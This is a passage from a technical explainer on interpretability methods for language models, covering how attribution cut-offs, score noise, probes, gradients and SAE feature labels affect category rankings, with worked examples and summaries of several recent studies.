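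Some of the gain probably comes from selecting more tokens, because agreement generally rises with k until every method selects the whole sentence. A method that selects 7.3 tokens therefore has an advantage over one that selects two. Even so, the study showed fairly early that the cut-off can make two attribution methods seem to disagree more than they do.

The neighbour condition adds its own bias to comparisons between word classes. In the example, "old" has a higher score than "port" but is excluded because it stands next to "ships". Adjectives and determiners usually stand next to nouns, so the condition would often exclude them. It also has no obvious equivalent for attention heads or SAE features, which don't come in a sequence like words. Only the other condition, an above-average score, can be applied to them. In the 13-unit example, the average absolute score is 0.115. Five units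 exceed it, and the relation and entity categories tie with two each.

In their 2024 follow-up, Kamp and colleagues kept both conditions when comparing phrases with single tokens. They explain that without the neighbour condition, groups of adjacent high-scoring tokens would raise k and inflate the agreement. They note that earlier rules of this kind did not explicitly account for negative scores, and they tried other thresholds. Negative scores lower the average. If we keep the signs in the 13-unit example, the average falls to 0.087. The relation unit at −0.18 is no longer selected, the entity unit at 0.11 is selected instead, and entity leads by three to one.

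### Category results at several cut-offs

It is more informative to report a category comparison at several cut-offs, as Proietti, Capobianco and Toneva (2026) did in *Fine-grained Analysis of Brain-LLM Alignment through Input Attribution*. They studied which words help a language model predict the next word, and which help predict a reader's brain activity. They used five language models with one to two billion parameters, and brain scans of eight people reading a chapter of a Harry Potter book. To predict brain activity, they trained a linear model to map a language model's activations to the activity at each point in the brain. They then used integrated gradients to score how much each word affected the error of each kind of prediction.

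Each word in the chapter has semantic, syntactic and discourse annotations. The semantic ones describe its meaning, based on which words it tends to occur with. The syntactic ones give its part of speech and grammatical relations, and the discourse ones mark story content such as characters, speech, movement and emotion. For each cut-off, Proietti and colleagues took the smallest set of words that reached 10%, 60% or 80% of the total attribution. A category's score was the share of its annotations that fell on those words. This is a better measure than a plain count, which favours large categories.

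The main contrast held at all three cut-offs, so it is unlikely that one lucky cut-off produced it. Next-word prediction relied more on syntactic information, while brain prediction was more balanced and relied more on semantic and discourse information. The three cut-offs are not independent tests, however, because the words in the top 10% are also in the top 60% and the top 80%. The contrast also held when integrated gradients was replaced with gradient times input or with SmoothGrad, which averages scores over noisy copies of the input.

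The measured overlap between the two tasks depends heavily on the cut-off. Proietti and colleagues divided the number of words important for both tasks by the number important for at least one. This ratio was between 0.1 and 0.2 for cut-offs up to 10% and over 0.8 at 98%, so one could report either that the tasks use mostly different words or that they use mostly the same ones. For comparison, the researchers drew 100 pairs of random word sets of the same sizes. At cut-offs up to 80%, the real sets overlapped more than the random ones, so the tasks share more words than chance would predict, even where they share few.

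The cut-off also changed where the important words appeared. At 60%, the important words for next-word prediction had one peak near the end of the context and another at the beginning. At 10%, the important words for both tasks were much closer to the end. Someone who looked only at the top 10% could easily have missed the role of the opening words.

At the study's 60% cut-off, the words selected for next-word prediction covered about 13% of the semantic annotations, and those selected for brain prediction covered about 28%. This difference is weak evidence that brain prediction relies more on meaning, because its attribution was also spread over more words, as the paper acknowledges, and a set with twice as many words will cover roughly twice as much of any category. Comparing the three categories within one task avoids this problem, since they all use the same set of words.

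Arora and colleagues varied another kind of cut-off in ADAG. Before a language model describes what activates a cluster of neurons, the pipeline highlights the tokens with the highest input scores. One rule sets the threshold at the kth highest score in the whole dataset. The other uses the highest percentile from a list that still highlights at least k different pieces of text. They tried both rules with k set to 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16, and the percentile rule with k = 1 gave the best descriptions. They judged the descriptions by how well they predict the scores, so the results don't directly show whether the cut-off changes which cluster ranks first. They also did not vary the 0.5% cut-off that determines which neurons enter the clusters. The highlighting could still affect a ranking indirectly if it changed the labels and a researcher then merged clusters with similar labels.

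A study of images gives a clear example of a threshold that reverses a ranking, although it ranks attribution methods and not categories. Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, tested seven methods on an image classifier that detects melanoma. For each of 500 photographs of skin lesions, every method produced a map of the important pixels. Aksoy kept the pixels above a threshold and measured their overlap with the outline of the lesion, where 1 is a perfect match. These are the results for three of the methods:

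| Method | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.7 | Area under the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth of the seven methods at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7. Its score stays the same because it assigns values to whole patches of the image, and its map selects the same area at all three thresholds. It rises in the ranking only because the other methods' scores fall.

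Aksoy writes that the threshold can change rankings by over 200 percentage points, but this figure is based on scores rather than ranks. For each method, Aksoy calculated the percentage by which the area under the curve is above or below the score at a single threshold. For plain integrated gradients, this percentage goes from −33% at a threshold of 0.3 to +203% at 0.7, a swing of about 236 points, yet the method ranks last at all three thresholds. The area under the curve, which Aksoy recommends, combines the scores at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. This removes the need to pick one threshold but still assumes that all of them matter equally. Overlap with the lesion also doesn't show which pixels the classifier used.

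### Near-ties between units

A category's rank can also change because the unit scores are noisy. LIME and sampled Shapley values use random numbers, so running them twice on the same prompt gives slightly different scores, and units with similar scores may swap places. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, propose a way to find out how far down a ranking one can trust the order. They run the method many times on the same input and estimate the distribution of each unit's score. They then calculate how well any two distributions p and q are separated:

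d(p, q) = 1 − (area under the lower of the two curves at each point) / (area under the higher of the two at each point)

The separation between two units is 0 if their score distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. A ranking is k-stable if k is the largest number for which the top k units are all separated by at least a chosen value, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9. They apply this threshold to every pair among the top k in their formula, but mention only neighbouring pairs in their explanation. The two versions can give different results if some scores vary much more than others.

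If two scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation, a separation of 0.9 puts their averages about 2.7 standard deviations apart. Suppose every score in the 13-unit example has a standard deviation of 0.01. The units at 0.30 and 0.20 are well separated, but those at 0.20 and 0.18 are not, so the ranking is only 2-stable.

That matters little here, because the units at 0.20 and 0.18 are both relation units, so swapping them doesn't change any category count. Conti and colleagues also define a version for groups, which compares only the units inside the cut-off with those outside. At k = 1, 3 and 6, the nearest scores on either side of the cut-off differ by at least 0.03, so all three groups pass. At k = 10 the group fails because the scores on either side are 0.07 and 0.06, but both belong to format units, so swapping them wouldn't change the count either. Noise of this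 size is therefore unlikely to change the leading category at any of the four cut-offs, but the leader still depends on which cut-off is used. Running the method more often would make the scores more precise but would not settle which k to use.

Conti and colleagues tested their measure on four tabular datasets, including medical records and customer data. With LIME on the customer data, the top six input variables formed a clearly separate group in about 60% of cases, but the top four did so in only about 30%, so a small k isn't automatically safer than a large one. If a study has to use a single cut-off, it makes sense to put it at a visible gap in the scores.

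A stable ranking can still be wrong. Conti and colleagues note that a method that always gives each variable the same arbitrary number would be perfectly stable. Gradient times input has no random component, so repeated runs produce identical scores, and testing a method like this requires changing the prompts.

### The same task with different prompts

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much the choice of prompts can matter. It studied circuits, which are sets of connections between attention heads and MLP blocks that can perform a task largely without the rest of the model. In the copying task it used, the model sees a list of words, then the first five again, and has to produce the sixth. The researchers used four sets of words, from rarer to more common, and a fifth that mixed them. For each set, they drew new prompts three times and each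 time extracted a circuit from each of five models in the Pythia family of small open models, which gave 75 circuits.

Labelling connections by the word group in which they appear can suggest that circuits have specialised parts for rare and common words, even when the connections depend heavily on which prompts were drawn. In the largest model, only 15.4% of the connections appeared under all five conditions. But two circuits from the same word group had, on average, only 38.5% of their combined connections in common, compared with 36.6% for circuits from different groups. Of the connections that appeared in only one word group, just 1–2% appeared in all three draws of prompts. A category score for "rare-word connections" would therefore have consisted almost entirely of connections that a new set of prompts would replace.

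Bayat Makou and colleagues also tested what these connections do by starting with the ones common to all five conditions and adding those specific to one word group. The added connections improved performance on the other groups 81% to 97% as much as on that group, depending on the model, so little of the benefit was specific to rare or common words. The researchers also trained small models to use different components for two rules, and the same procedure found the difference. This makes it less likely that their tests were too insensitive.

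The study's extraction algorithm also uses a cut-off, removing a connection if doing so changes the output by less than a threshold. Moving this threshold one step up or down made the circuits two to three times smaller or larger, but changed the measure of shared benefit by at most 5.5 percentage points. The threshold therefore affected the list of units much more than the conclusion about what those units do. Since the study compared connections and not functional categories, its numbers don't apply directly to a score for Texas features, but they do show that three sets of prompts can be enough to reveal that a category doesn't replicate.

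### A procedure for checking a ranking

These checks take little extra computation once the scores and labels exist:

1. Plot the rank of every category against k, from 1 to the total number of units, for both counts and sums. Then report the range over which the leader stays in front. "Relation has the largest absolute sum from k = 3 to 11" is much more useful than a result for k = 6 alone.
2. Shuffle the labels among the units several thousand times, keep the size of each category the same, and draw the same curves. If scores tend to be higher in some layers, shuffle only within layers. To claim that a category stands out at some k, compare its best result over all values of k with the best result in each shuffle.
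3. Draw a new sample of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recalculate the scores and the ranking. Do this many times and record how often each category comes first. The sample should consist of prompts and not individual units, because units from the same prompt are not independent. Anyone who picks k by looking at the plot should report the result on new prompts.
4. Add a statistic that uses the whole ranking and needs no cut-off.

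A good candidate for the last step is the running sum from gene set enrichment analysis. Biologists use it to test whether a set of related genes is concentrated near one end of a long ranked list. For a category C, the sum starts at 0 and moves down the ranking one unit at a time:

if the unit is in C, add 1 / n(C)

if it is not, subtract 1 / (n − n(C))

The sum always ends at 0, and the statistic is its furthest point from 0. A large positive value means the category's units are concentrated near the top of the ranking, and a large negative value means they are concentrated near the bottom. For the entity category, the first three units in the ranking are misses and lower the sum to −0.3. The next three are hits and raise it to 0.7, which is its furthest point from 0 and therefore the statistic.

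With only 13 units, we can work out exactly how often random labels would do as well:

| Category | Furthest point | Chance of a value at least this extreme in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| Relation | 0.91 | 3.8% |
| Entity | 0.70 | 7.0% |
| Output-promoting | 0.50 and −0.50 | 35% in either direction |
| Format | −0.86 | 0.4% |

We tested four categories in two directions, so a cautious correction multiplies each percentage by eight. Relation's 3.8% becomes 31%, which is too high to count as evidence. Only the result for format stays below 5%, at 3.3%. The best-supported finding in this ranking is therefore that format units are individually weak, even though format leads at k = 10 and has the largest total.

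The running sum still depends on how we rank the units and how large we make each step. If we rank them by signed instead of absolute score, one relation unit drops to last place and entity has the highest score, 0.80. The usual version in genomics also gives larger steps to units with higher scores. With steps proportional to the absolute scores, the first output-promoting unit alone raises its category to 0.94, ahead of relation at 0.91. In every version, the statistic measures how concentrated a category is in the ranking, so it can't support a claim that an output came "mostly" from that category.

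Shuffling labels also treats the units as interchangeable. If an SAE splits one Texas feature into three near-copies, they will probably have similar scores and the same label, so the running sum will count three hits instead of one. The percentages in the table would then be too low. Biologists face the same problem with genes that are active together, and they often shuffle patients between the sick and healthy groups instead of shuffling genes. A study that compares two sets of prompts can likewise shuffle prompts between the sets, which preserves the relationships between units.

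Finally, the statistic removes the cut-off only within the list, and in an attribution graph the list is usually what remains after pruning. If pruning had removed 100 weaker units from the Dallas example, none of them format units, restoring them would put all the format units in the top 12 of 113 and change the running sum for format from −0.86 to 0.94.

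## Why a high score may show only a correlation

Pooled activations, correlations and probe weights show association at most, and so does any category score added up from them. A category scored this way can rank first at every cut-off and still have no effect on the output.

### Two activations that always agree

Suppose two activations in a model, h1 and h2, are equal on every natural prompt, and the output F is always twice their common value. Two formulas fit the data perfectly:

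F = 2·h1

F = 2·h2

If two activations, h1 and h2, are equal in every recorded example and the output F is always twice their value, then F = 2·h1 and F = 2·h2 both fit the data. Under the first formula, changing h2 alone does nothing. Under the second, raising h2 by 1 raises the output by 2. Recorded activations and outputs can't show which formula is right, since h1 and h2 have the same average and the same correlation with the output. Many other formulas fit equally well. F = 2·h1 + t·(h2 − h1) matches every recorded output for any number t, because h2 − h1 is always 0 in the recordings. Raising h2 alone by 1 then changes the output by t, which could be 2, 0 or −50.

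More prompts help only if h1 and h2 differ on some of them. Intervening on h2 settles the question immediately, as does calculating the gradient, which anyone with access to the model's weights can do.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. They want to know the first-order effect of an intervention, which is the product behind attribution patching, averaged over prompts:

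α = average of (change made to the activations) × (gradient of F)

Natural prompts vary the activations in some directions but not in others. If the average change made by an intervention lies even partly in a direction that natural prompts don't vary, the recorded activations and outputs are compatible with every value of α. Like the example, which used t·(h2 − h1), the proof adds to F a linear term that is zero on all natural activations but changes F's slope in that direction.

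The theorem assumes that F is a smooth function of the activations at the chosen layer, and that the intervention adds something to those activations while keeping the part that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It also assumes that the scores come from the model's own output, perhaps with some noise. Its most important assumption is that adding any linear term to a candidate for F gives another candidate. A researcher with good reason to rule out some candidates could learn more from the same records. A real network also has only one F, and a backward pass gives its slope. The theorem therefore limits what we can learn from activations and outputs alone, but it doesn't make the effect unknowable.

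In their experiments, Guo and colleagues compared prompts in groups of at most eleven, so the activations within a group could vary in at most ten directions. The activations at a single token position have between 768 and 4,096 dimensions, depending on the model. For the typical steering intervention, over 99.9% of the change, measured by its length, lay outside the observed directions. Larger groups would cover more directions, so this figure applies to the sampled prompts, not to every prompt the model could receive.

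### Three sources of error in a probe's prediction

To compare a correlation with an intervention, we need to turn it into a predicted change. A linear probe does this by multiplying the slope of the output on a feature's activation by the average change that the intervention makes. Guo and colleagues show that the difference between this prediction and α is exactly the sum of three terms:

probe's prediction − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance

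Each row of this table has only one nonzero term. The examples come from their appendix, and the last column gives the average change in F when we carry out the whole intervention:

| Nonzero term | Activations | F | Intervention | Probe's prediction | α | Full effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | h is −1 or 1 | h³ | add 1 to h | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | h1 = h2 | h2 | add 1 to h1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
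| Edit-gradient covariance | h is 0 or 2 | h²/4 | set h to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The Stein residual comes from curvature. In the first row, a straight line through the two observed points has a slope of 1, but the curve has a slope of 3 at both points. The residual is zero if F is a straight line or if the activations follow a normal distribution. SAE features are far from normally distributed, since they are zero most of the time.

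The omitted-variable term describes the problem from the opening example. When h1 rises on a natural prompt, h2 rises with it, and the probe attributes the result to h1. In a language model, thousands of activations change together whenever the topic changes, so a probe on one feature can easily include the effects of many others. The term also covers differences in position. A probe that uses only the final token predicts no change from removing a feature that fires only on earlier tokens, however much that feature matters.

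The edit-gradient covariance appears when the size of the change varies between prompts. Steering adds the same amount to every prompt, so the covariance is zero. Ablation removes a lot where the feature is strong and nothing where it's inactive. If the output is also more sensitive where the feature is strong, as in the third row, multiplying the average change by the average slope gives the wrong average effect.

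The third row also shows why α alone isn't conclusive. Setting h to 0 lowers F by 0.5 on average, exactly as the probe predicts. α overstates this effect by a factor of two because the slope is steep at h = 2 but the curve flattens as h falls to 0.

### Predictions against ablations

Guo and colleagues tested how much this matters in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, using one published SAE per model. The eleven tasks included naming capitals and languages, giving antonyms, indirect object identification and arithmetic. They chose features using 7,063 prompts and measured effects using another 1,755. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, to stop the probes from merely telling one answer from another.

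The researchers selected candidate features with FDFI, a statistical method that allows for correlations between features. For each feature, they then compared the steering effect predicted by a final-token probe with the effect predicted by the gradient. The gradient's prediction was typically only 3% to 5% as large as the probe's. Noise in the probes can't explain a gap this large, because in 20,000 simulations where the true values were equal, the typical ratio was never as small as the one observed.

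They also removed single features and checked whether each method had predicted the direction in which the answer's log-probability would move:

| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probe scores worse than a coin toss because a prediction of zero counts as a miss, and the probe predicts zero whenever a feature is inactive on the final token. A fairer comparison covers only the 331 combinations of feature and task where both methods predicted more than a negligible effect. They agreed on the direction of the effect in 217 of these (66%), which is better than chance but far from reliable. Even where they agreed, the probe typically predicted an effect 7.5 to 11 times as large as the other method did.

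Guo and colleagues tried to fix this by using all the token positions instead of only the last one. The probe then failed to register the intervention in at most 2% of cases. But it still overstated the effects, and its direction differed from the gradient's in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the version of the probe.

In one example, Gemma-2-9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 34.9% after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for the task of naming a country's language. Removing the first-ranked feature raised the probability to 35.3%, and removing the 23rd-ranked one raised it to 40.3%. The gradient predicted both changes closely. The 23rd feature had therefore been lowering the probability of "Turkish", which a ranking by importance alone wouldn't show.

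This example was chosen after the overall results were known, by a rule that required the gradient-based selection to have the larger effect. The effects on other prompts are smaller. Removing the 23rd feature raised "Arabic" from 44.8% to 46.2% for Lebanon and "Italian" from 62.2% to 62.9% for Italy. The example shows that such reversals happen, but the table above is better evidence of how often the methods differ.

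Gradients have limits too. For features that FDFI had selected, Guo and colleagues steered by increasing amounts in 28 combinations of model and task, and checked which ranking put the feature with the largest response per unit of steering first:

| Amount of steering | Gradient | FDFI | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 28 of 28 | 4 | 2 |
| 1 × maximum activation | 16 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 × maximum activation | 10 | 4 | 3 |
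| 5 × maximum activation | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A random choice would be right about 3.3 times. The gradient predicts the effects of small changes very well, but it does little better than guessing for very large ones. At five times a feature's maximum activation, the response differed from the gradient's prediction by more than half the predicted value for about 65% to 74% of the features. Published steering experiments often use large multiples, so a score based on small changes is weak support for them. Ablations also show that the gradient can predict the direction of a change correctly but get its size wrong. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was above 0.94 in GPT-2 and Llama, but only about 0.6 in the two Gemma models. A gradient also can't detect a feature if another feature would replace its effect, as the two interchangeable Texas features showed.

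The observational scores also did better in one comparison than these results would suggest. The researchers used different methods to choose sets of up to ten features, then removed each set on new prompts. Removing the sets chosen by gradient had a larger effect than removing those chosen by correlation, rank test or probe coefficient in all 28 combinations. The gradient sets also had a larger effect than the FDFI sets in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty range for the average difference included zero. A good observational method may therefore find a useful group of features even when it ranks the individual features badly.

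### Alignment with a probe, and whether a feature fires

Another common way to score features is to compare their directions with a probe's. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, tested this on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The model had to judge factual statements "True" or "False", under an instruction to answer incorrectly. Their probe is a direction at layer 20 that separates true statements from false ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.98. (AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

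They ranked the 16,384 SAE features by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how steeply the model's preference for "True" over "False" changes with each feature. The top 200 of the two rankings had 22 features in common. Chance would give 2.4, so the rankings are related, but they mostly pick different features. The researchers then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the answer changed:

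| Features removed | Answers that changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Steepest gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

Removing the most aligned features moved the probe's reading over three times as much as removing the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. It also removed more than twice as much of the residual stream, so the weaker effect on the answers isn't due to a smaller intervention. All the answers were still a valid "True" or "False", so general damage to the model is unlikely to explain the changes.

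The first row supports using the probe. Tiwari and colleagues trained a mask to reproduce the probe's reading from as few features as possible, so the selection depended on how strongly each feature fired as well as on its alignment. The mask used no information about the model's answers beyond what was in the probe, yet the 16 features it selected changed the most answers. Removing the probe's entire direction changed only slightly more, 18.1%. Probe-based scores can therefore find features that affect the model's answers if they take activation into account, at least when the probe's direction itself has an effect.

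The gradient's poor result seems to contradict Guo and colleagues, but the two studies used different scores. Tiwari and colleagues ranked features by the average size of the gradient alone. That ranks a feature with a steep gradient highly even if it almost never fires and removing it changes nothing. Guo and colleagues multiplied the gradient by the change that the ablation makes. Leaving out that factor may explain most of the disagreement, and gradient times activation would have been a fairer score to include in the table.

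These features also push the model towards the word "True". In a run with 800 statements, removing the 16 features that were high in both rankings changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. Calling them "truth features" would claim more than this result shows, because it suggests that removing them affects how well the model tracks the facts.

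Tiwari and colleagues left out a second type of probe, logistic regression, because the features with the largest weights changed with the strength of regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. Training accuracy was between 98% and 100% at every strength they tried, but the weakest and strongest settings shared only about four of their top 30 features. A category score based on these weights would therefore depend heavily on a setting that has little to do with the language model.

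### Scores that explain the probe

SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) applied it to SAE features in GPT-2 Small. They trained two probes, one linear and one small neural network, to predict from layer 7 features whether a film review was positive. They used SHAP to score how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction. To check the scores, they steered 116 features one at a time in GPT-2 itself and measured how much the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed.

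Three methods of explaining the neural-network probe (SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input) gave fairly similar scores, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 between them. Their correlations with the size of the measured effects were only 0.20 to 0.28, and their correlations with the direction of those effects were close to zero or slightly negative. Methods that explain the same probe can therefore give similar scores even when those scores are a poor guide to GPT-2.

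SHAP was explaining only the probe, so a low correlation with GPT-2's behaviour doesn't show that the explanation was wrong. But the comparison is still useful, because studies of SAE features often draw conclusions about the model from a probe in the same way.

Averaging signed SHAP scores over sentences can also discard information about the direction of a feature's effect. For a linear probe, a feature's average SHAP score is its probe weight multiplied by the difference between its mean activation on the 2,000 test sentences and on 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so this difference is mostly sampling noise, and its sign is close to arbitrary. The probe weight alone, which is the simplest score, doesn't have this problem, and it predicted the direction of the steering effects with a correlation of 0.41, the best result in the main test.

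Scores for individual sentences did better on direction, but some of their apparent success in predicting the size of effects came from inactive features. Removing an inactive feature has no effect, so any score that is low for inactive features will seem to predict effects well. With the linear probe, the sentence scores had a correlation of 0.41 with the size of the ablation effects, against −0.27 for the averaged scores. When Xie and Al-Moubayed looked only at features that were active in the sentence, the correlations were 0.20 for the sentence scores and 0.29 for the averaged scores. Tests of a category score should therefore leave out inactive units, or at least report the results without them as well.

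The researchers also edited sentences so they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the features whose activation had changed with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted the one sentiment word from a sentence, the AUROC was 0.52, barely above guessing. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features. Because SHAP did so poorly on deletions, a low score for "negative sentiment" features on a neutral sentence is poor evidence that their absence didn't influence the output.

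This study used one small, old model and one SAE. The contrast between "wonderful" and "awful" is also a rough measure of sentiment, and it moved in the expected direction for only 70% to 77% of the edited sentences. The weak correlations could partly reflect this rough measure.

### When a feature fires and what it does

Most of these failures come from treating two properties of a feature as one. In an SAE, separate sets of weights control them:

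z = max(0, e·h + b)

contribution to the activations = z × d

The encoder weights e and the constant b determine when the feature fires, given the model's activations h. The decoder direction d determines what the feature contributes when it fires. Some SAEs use a threshold other than zero, but the division is the same. A label based on passages where the feature fires describes when it fires, while its effect on the output depends on what it contributes and how later layers process that contribution. These need not match, so a feature that fires on "Dallas" may promote "Texas", suppress "Houston" or have no noticeable effect on the next word.

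The weights give a first estimate of the output side without any prompts:

direct effect on a word's logit ≈ z × (d·u)

Here u is the direction in the last layer that raises the logit of that word. If d·u is large for "Austin" and near zero for other cities, we have good reason to call this a "say Austin" feature. Since d and u are fixed, two features that always fire together can still get different values, which solves the problem of h1 and h2 for direct effects. But the formula ignores the layers in between. A Texas feature in a middle layer may hardly affect "Austin" directly and still matter a lot because later features respond to it. We need gradients or interventions for such features.

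In the "Turkish" example, removing the first-ranked feature changed the activations four times as much as removing the 23rd. Yet per unit of change, the gradient predicted an effect about 75 times as large for the 23rd. The first-ranked feature was very active on the prompt, but the answer was almost insensitive to it.

A feature can even have the right direction and never fire. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a toy model that compresses 32 known features into 8 dimensions and represents 22 of the features well. Researchers often count a known feature as recovered if some SAE direction has a cosine similarity of at least 0.90 with it, ignoring the sign. By this standard, a well-trained SAE and a deliberately poor one both appeared to recover all 22. But 17 of the matching SAE features in the poor SAE, and 2 in the good one, never fired when the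 known feature was present, so removing them had no effect. Some of these matches were almost perfect, with similarities up to 0.9998.

The cases that persist in good SAEs arise because matching ignores the sign of the similarity. A model may save space by using exactly opposite directions, +v and −v, for two features that rarely occur together. An SAE feature with direction +v then matches both, since its similarity with the second is −1, but it fires only for the first because activations can't be negative. In the poor SAE, many matches were silent for a different reason. These SAEs keep only the few strongest features on each input, and the matching one often wasn't among them.

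The SAE feature can still be useful for steering. Subtracting a multiple of +v from the activations adds the same multiple of −v, the second known feature. Bal found five opposite pairs in which steering had a strong, specific effect but ablation had exactly zero effect. So a successful steering experiment doesn't show that a feature was active on the original prompt, and an ablation with no effect doesn't show that the feature's direction has no influence.

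Bal also tried 83 concepts on a published SAE for GPT-2 Small. Only 7 had a close match, and 1 of those was silent. Seven cases are too few to estimate how common this is in real models. The same few SAE features were also the best match for dozens of unrelated concepts, which is more worrying for anyone who labels features by their nearest concept.

For a category score, it is safest to record both what activates each unit and how the unit affects the output, as ADAG's input and output profiles do. "Fires on Texan places" and "raises the logit of Austin" can be separate labels, and a claim about what produced the answer needs the second.

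### What happens to the errors in a sum

Adding up single scores cancels some of their errors, but not all. Suppose a category has 25 units that each contribute 0.10, and each score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.10. A single score is nearly useless because its error is as large as the effect. The total, however, is 2.5 with a standard deviation of 0.10 × √25 = 0.5, an error of 20%. With 100 such units, the error falls to 10%.

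A bias shared by every unit doesn't average out as more units are added. If each unit in a category contributes 0.10 and the method overstates it by 0.05, the total for 25 units is 3.75 instead of 2.5, and for 100 units it is 15 instead of 10. Both scores are 50% too high, but the larger sample makes the second look more precise. If a rival category truly contributes 3.0 and is scored without bias, the 25-unit category wrongly ranks above it.

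The errors in this section often affect some categories more than others, which can change the ranking. A probe on the final token gives a score of zero to every feature that fires only earlier in the prompt. On the Dallas prompt, that would probably include most "Dallas" features, while "say Austin" features would keep their scores or have them inflated. Adding more Dallas features to the category would only add zeros. Because categories differ in where and how often their features fire, there is little reason to expect all their scores to be overstated by the same factor, which would leave the ranking unchanged.

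Independence is also a strong assumption for units that we grouped because they are similar. If the errors of any two units have a correlation of 0.3, the standard deviation of the total for 25 units is 1.4 instead of 0.5. Adding units then helps less and less, and the standard deviation never falls below 55% of the total in this example.

Summing absolute scores turns even independent noise into an upward bias. If 100 units have no effect and their scores have a standard deviation of 0.01, the signed total will usually be within 0.2 of zero. The absolute scores add up to about 0.8, because positive and negative errors no longer cancel. This inflates the totals of large categories of irrelevant units the most.

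Real effects can also cancel, as those of the two relation units did. When Tiwari and colleagues removed more and more of the features near the top of both their rankings, the share of changed answers rose to 31% at 96 features but fell to 10% at all 126, because the last 30 had the opposite effect. A score that added up the importance of all 126 would have kept rising.

A small number of single ablations can reveal a bias shared by the units in a category. We could take 20 random units from each category, remove them one at a time, and divide each category's total measured effect by its total score. If the result is 0.7 for Texas features and 0.2 for "say Austin" features, the scores overstate the second category's effect more than the first's, and the raw totals can't be safely compared. Similar ratios would make the ranking more credible.

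## Testing a category by intervening on its members

Ablating 20 units per category one at a time shows how much the scores overstate the units' effects, but not whether the units perform the function the category is named for. If "Austin" becomes less likely when we remove the Texas features, those features may have supplied the state, or something the model uses for any question about places. To tell which, we have to change the whole category, change comparable units outside it in the same way, and measure more than one answer.

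The test has five steps. Researchers should fix the labels and write down the results they expect before the first run.

1. Choose an intervention that fits the claim. If the claim is that the model needs Texas features to answer, remove them. If the claim is that they determine which capital the model names, replace them with another state's features.
2. Build matched controls. The control units should match the category in number and layer. They should also be active on the prompt, and the intervention should change the activations by a similar amount, since removing features that never fired does nothing. A single prompt needs many control sets. A random set would beat three others by luck one time in four, and 19 others one time in 20.
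3. Measure the effect that the label implies. Swapping Texas for California should make the model answer "Sacramento", which is a stricter requirement than no longer answering "Austin".
4. Measure effects that shouldn't occur. Without its Texas features, the model should still complete "The capital of France is" correctly and still write fluent English.
5. Vary the strength. An effect that appears only at twenty times a feature's normal activation is weak evidence about what the feature normally does.

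The right controls for step 2 depend on the question. Controls with the same number of units in the same layers test whether the category matters more than an arbitrary part of the network. A category of high-scoring units will often pass that test even if its label is meaningless, because high-scoring units tend to be influential. To test the label, the control units need equally high scores.

### Swapping one state for another

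Birardi and Paulo carried out most of these steps on the groups that their probe-prompting rules produced in Gemma-2-2B. To move the model from Dallas to Oakland, for example, they ran the Dallas prompt, suppressed the features named after Dallas, Texas and Austin, and amplified the features from the Oakland graph named after Oakland, California and Sacramento. They added each feature's direction to the residual stream, scaled by its original activation and a multiplier, which by default was −2 for suppression and 20 for amplification. A swap counted as a hit if "Sacramento", or a recognisable part of it, appeared in the text the model then wrote.

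Birardi and Paulo tested every ordered pair of the 50 states, as well as three smaller domains: the author of the book a character appears in, the founder of the company that makes a product, and the first name of the artist who made a painting. In each domain the features fall into three fields, which for the states are city, state and capital. They tried all seven combinations of fields for every pair. When a swap failed at the default strength, they tried multipliers from 0.1 to 20, then up to six more values in the range where the output changed fastest.

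They built two controls. The matched random sets have the same number of features in the same layers, taken from outside all the concept groups in the domain. Each pair got three such sets. The top-k sets ignore the labels and take the most influential features in each graph until their total influence equals that of the labelled features. These are the hit rates:

| Domain | Pairs | All three fields, default strength | Best single combination for the domain | Best combination and strength for each pair | Matched random | Top-k |
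|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 2,450 | 31.4% | 43.6% | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Book authors | 90 | 6.7% | 66.7% | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Company founders | 132 | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| Painters | 90 | 4.4% | 6.7% | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

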